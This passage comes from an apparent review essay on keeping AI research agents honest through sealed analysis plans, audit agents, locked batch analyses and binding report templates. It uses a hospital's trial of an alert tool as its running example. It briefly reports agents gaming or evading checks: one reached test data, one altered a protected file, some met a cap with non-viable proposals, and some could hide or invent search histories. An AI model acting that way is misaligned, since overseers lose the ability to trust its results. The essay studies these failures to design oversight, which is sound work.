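Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of the effect. In a test, the revised review layer accepted none of 16 invalid analyses. But they built that test after finding the error, and with only 16 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 19%. The hospital could make the same mistake if its script counted any significant difference as a success for Tool B. Before sealing the script, it should run it on invented trials, including one in which Tool B is clearly worse.

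A seal can also hold when the result is unwelcome. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, followed a project on government funding guidelines whose planned test used years of data that the team had never read. The test failed, and the project withdrew the claim and stopped, as its frozen rule required. Without a control group, we can't tell what the team would have done without the seal. The same person produced the work and settled disputes about it.

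The most encouraging results for a separate checker come from *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). The system saves every query, program and result in a record that "audit agents" outside the research process can search. In a test with planted errors, an audit agent reached an F1 score of 96.5%, far above what earlier auditors achieved with logs and code, though the tasks differ. People who could question an audit agent were also much better at finding planted errors than people who had only the paper and code. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but the audit also caught an agent that had actually gained access to the test data while developing a model. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and reran the work.

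### Paying for every attempt

A complete log also makes it possible to count every attempt against a presenter. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose the Discovery Certification Protocol for claims that an AI agent has discovered something useful. The protocol requires the task, model, baseline, budget and statistical rules to be registered before the agent starts. In the main audits, Ning and colleagues divided a total error allowance of 5% among seven checks, giving four of them 0.5% each and the other three 1% each. Every audit uses up its allowance once it starts, even if it is abandoned, so a presenter can't start 20 audits and report only the one that passed.

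The central check tests whether fresh copies of the agent can reach the same score without the experimental results. If one can, the score alone doesn't show that the agent learned anything from its experiments. In two audits on real data, none of 96 fresh attempts succeeded. The upper limit on the success rate, at 99% confidence, is 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or about 4.7%. A method that works 1% of the time would still have a 38% chance of failing all 96 attempts.

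A baseline can mislead even when it is registered in advance. In one audit, the agent had to estimate how well 16 versions of a yacht-data model would perform. It started with two values, measured eight and predicted the other six. It scored 0.77, while the registered baseline, which used the average of the first two values for the other 14, scored 0. Ning and colleagues report that adding the eight measurements to this baseline, without the agent's predictions, raises its score to 0.30. The registered rule required a gain of only 0.20, so an agent could have passed this check without predicting anything.

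In a separate audit on images of beans, Ning and colleagues relaxed a rule about extra files after scoring the fresh attempts, which turned an inconclusive result into a pass. They publish both verdicts and call the new one exploratory. No independent authority approved any of the audits, so none led to a formal certificate. The full audits cost between $33 and $61 each in model fees, which is cheap enough for routine use.

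### Room to explore under a lock

Agents are useful partly because they can try things, and they can still learn from the results when each analysis is fixed in advance. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a rule called Lock Before Reveal. The system splits an experiment into batches and fixes the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes. Those outcomes count once, under the locked analysis, and the agent may then use them to improve the analysis of the next batch.

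In the alert-tool trial, an agent might find in the first batch that adjusting for age makes the comparison more precise. It might then adjust for age from the second batch on, but it can't reanalyze the first batch.

He, Wu and colleagues tested this on 11 language models, giving each one 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The models had ten rounds to refine their analysis.

| Procedure | False positives |
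|---|---|
| Search the same data repeatedly and choose what to report | 11.1% |
| Lock each batch's analysis before revealing its outcomes | 6.8% |
| Use the model's first analysis, chosen before any results | 7.5% |

The lock removed the errors that came from searching. The error rate stayed somewhat above 5%, but so did the rate for analyses with no search. In other tests, locked agents produced confidence intervals 13% to 17% narrower on average than those from an unadjusted analysis, so they kept much of the benefit of exploring.

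The rule works because the agent can change the adjustment but not the outcome. If it could also switch from assigned cases to scored cases between batches, the final average would mix two quantities.

CONFIRM also allows exploration after a claim fails. The language model may propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. It may not change the central question, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, and each attempt makes the correction for multiple tests stricter. The software then tests the revisions that pass on data kept back from the search. When the model was told which gate had failed, 17% of the revisions tested on this data passed, compared with 7% when it was told only that the claim had failed. Wei and colleagues also had the model revise the deliberately flawed claims, and none of the 10,716 revisions passed.

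### Does misdirection only move?

A maker that names its outcome in advance can no longer pick whichever one happened to turn out best. This removes misdirection that depends on luck, rather than moving it elsewhere as a critic might argue. But a motivated maker still has at least seven ways to mislead, including using what it already knows about its product and choosing its words.

**The choice of question.** The maker's agent could propose comparing Tool B with a ward that has no alert tool and then follow every later step honestly. The hospital can prevent this by choosing the question itself, but then the agent can't pursue questions the hospital didn't think of, such as whether Tool B works much better at night. As a compromise, the hospital could let the agent suggest questions from old data and test them on new data.

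Brain Researcher used a model that predicts brain responses to sounds to screen 15 pairs of sound categories. With a researcher's approval, the system followed up the third-ranked pair because that pair's pattern was more consistent. It then tested the prediction on new sounds. Three sets from the same collections supported the prediction, but the test on four new collections was inconclusive, with a corrected p-value of 0.40. This approach requires collecting more data, and the result may turn out to be uninteresting.

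When people build the dataset, before the seal, they decide which wards take part, which records are complete and what counts as a cardiac arrest, and the plan takes these decisions as given. In one CONFIRM example, researchers had processed brain scans with four versions of the same software, and the version was related to the participants' ages. The confound gate detected this because the dataset recorded the version, but no gate can check a difference that nobody recorded.

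The hospital can seal the raw records along with the code that turns them into a dataset, and require a count of cases before and after each exclusion. The agent then can't fix a problem it notices later without declaring a deviation. It would keep most of its usefulness if it could clean the data while outcomes and tool assignments are hidden.

When an outside coding agent runs the analysis, Brain Researcher can miss trial runs because it records only the tools that the agent chooses to call. Zhou and Yu similarly acknowledge that their system can't detect text that someone pastes directly into an outside model. CONFIRM withholds any claim whose search history is unknown, so hiding the history gives no advantage, but someone could still benefit from inventing a short one.

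The strongest protection is for the hospital to hold the only copy of the outcomes and run all the code itself. If every logged test then tightens the threshold, exploring the data makes later tests harder to pass. Setting aside some cases for unrestricted exploration avoids this but leaves fewer for the final test.

Zhou and Yu mark each empty field with one of four codes, for data that someone should have collected, data that don't apply, data that haven't arrived yet and data that failed a check. A rate with a zero denominator appears as "undefined", so nobody can report it as 0% or 100%. The codes make omissions visible, but many fields in Zhou and Yu's own first report contain only these codes.

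A rule that treats every gap as a failure puts more pressure on presenters and can waste good work. In the yacht audit, an agent altered a protected file in one of 60 paired tests, and Ning and colleagues had to mark the whole check as incomplete, although the other 59 pairs were usable. Agents may also fill a field with something useless. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) studies how AI agents divide their measurements between new candidates and repeat tests. The researchers registered a cap on repeat orders, but agents in trial runs met it by proposing new names, most of them for candidates that weren't viable. The researchers withdrew the cap before the main run. A template author can find such problems by testing the form on agents first.

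Software can check the numbers in an agent's explanatory comment much more easily than its tone, and a language model can slant a summary while getting every fact right. Brain Researcher restricts some wording by rule, such as calling a link found in one dataset a "causal mechanism". The hospital could also require the verdict to come first, limit the comment to 100 words and ban figures that aren't in the table. A comment that short might leave out the one observation that explains a strange result, so the agent should be able to attach a longer note for anyone who wants it.

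Hiding the outcomes from an agent while it writes the plan does little if the agent can already roughly predict them. Chen and colleagues can't rule out that their models saw published findings from the same public datasets during training. Similarly, Tool B's maker can know that its tool declines hard cases without seeing the trial data.

New data help against memorized results, and having the hospital choose the denominator helps against the maker's knowledge of its product. Thomas and colleagues suggest building their protocol into automated research systems, so that a system commits to its analysis before the model it will test exists. This works only when a language model is being tested or does the measuring. The hospital could also use Ning and colleagues' idea of fresh attempts and ask several copies of the agent to predict the trial's result before the plan is sealed. If they usually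 get it right, the plan wasn't blind. The plan could still be good, since people who know a subject well also design better studies, but the hospital would know to examine the agent's choices more closely.

In CONFIRM, the language model writes the plan within fixed defaults, and a plan may make the thresholds stricter. If the model also wrote the defaults, it could choose gates that its preferred analyses always pass. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because the model might overlook the same problems when writing the rules as when doing the analysis. The language model critics that ignored mismatched scanning sites would probably not have required a gate for them.

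An outside author avoids this but may know too little about the data to ask for the right things. A badly chosen metric can be worse than no template. The agent could suggest fields, and people could decide which to adopt after trying them on deliberately flawed reports. Zhou and Yu also require anyone who proposes an amendment to declare whether they have seen the relevant results. If they have, the report must show the results under both the old and new rules.

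### Comparing agents with and without a template

No published study seems to compare the same agents reporting freely and under a full binding template. The test of Lock Before Reveal comes closest because it used the same models with and without a lock. But the lock covered only the analysis, and the test measured false positives, not what readers concluded. Wei and colleagues added CONFIRM to the panel of critics and cut the panel's acceptance of flawed claims from 23% to 0%, without losing any claims that both the panel and the literature supported. But CONFIRM filtered finished claims, and an agent that knew about the gates might have behaved differently. Chen and colleagues ran the same coding agent without Brain Researcher, but the prompts, budgets and human help differed, and they don't treat those sessions as a fair comparison.

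A suitable experiment could simulate trials of two alert tools, so that the experimenters know which tool misses fewer patients. In half of the trials, Tool B would decline hard cases and look better than it is. The same agents would report every trial in three ways: freely, with a template they may depart from, and under all eight steps. Half of the time, their instructions would be neutral, and the other half would ask them to help sell Tool B. Whoever writes the template shouldn't know how the experimenters built the trials.

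Each report would go to a hospital manager, who would choose a tool. The primary outcome would be the share of managers who choose the worse tool. If that share is 30% with free reports and 20% with bound reports, the experiment would need about 290 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

To measure how much the template limits exploration, the experimenters could plant a real but unplanned finding in some trials, such as the better results at night, and count how many managers learn of it. They could also have independent coders record whether each misleading element is in the question, the plan, the table or the comment. If the template only moves misdirection from one place to another, managers who read bound reports will choose the worse tool as often as those who read unbound ones, and the coders will find the misleading elements in different places.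 A fourth version, in which the agent drafts the template, would show how much the template's effect depends on someone else writing it.
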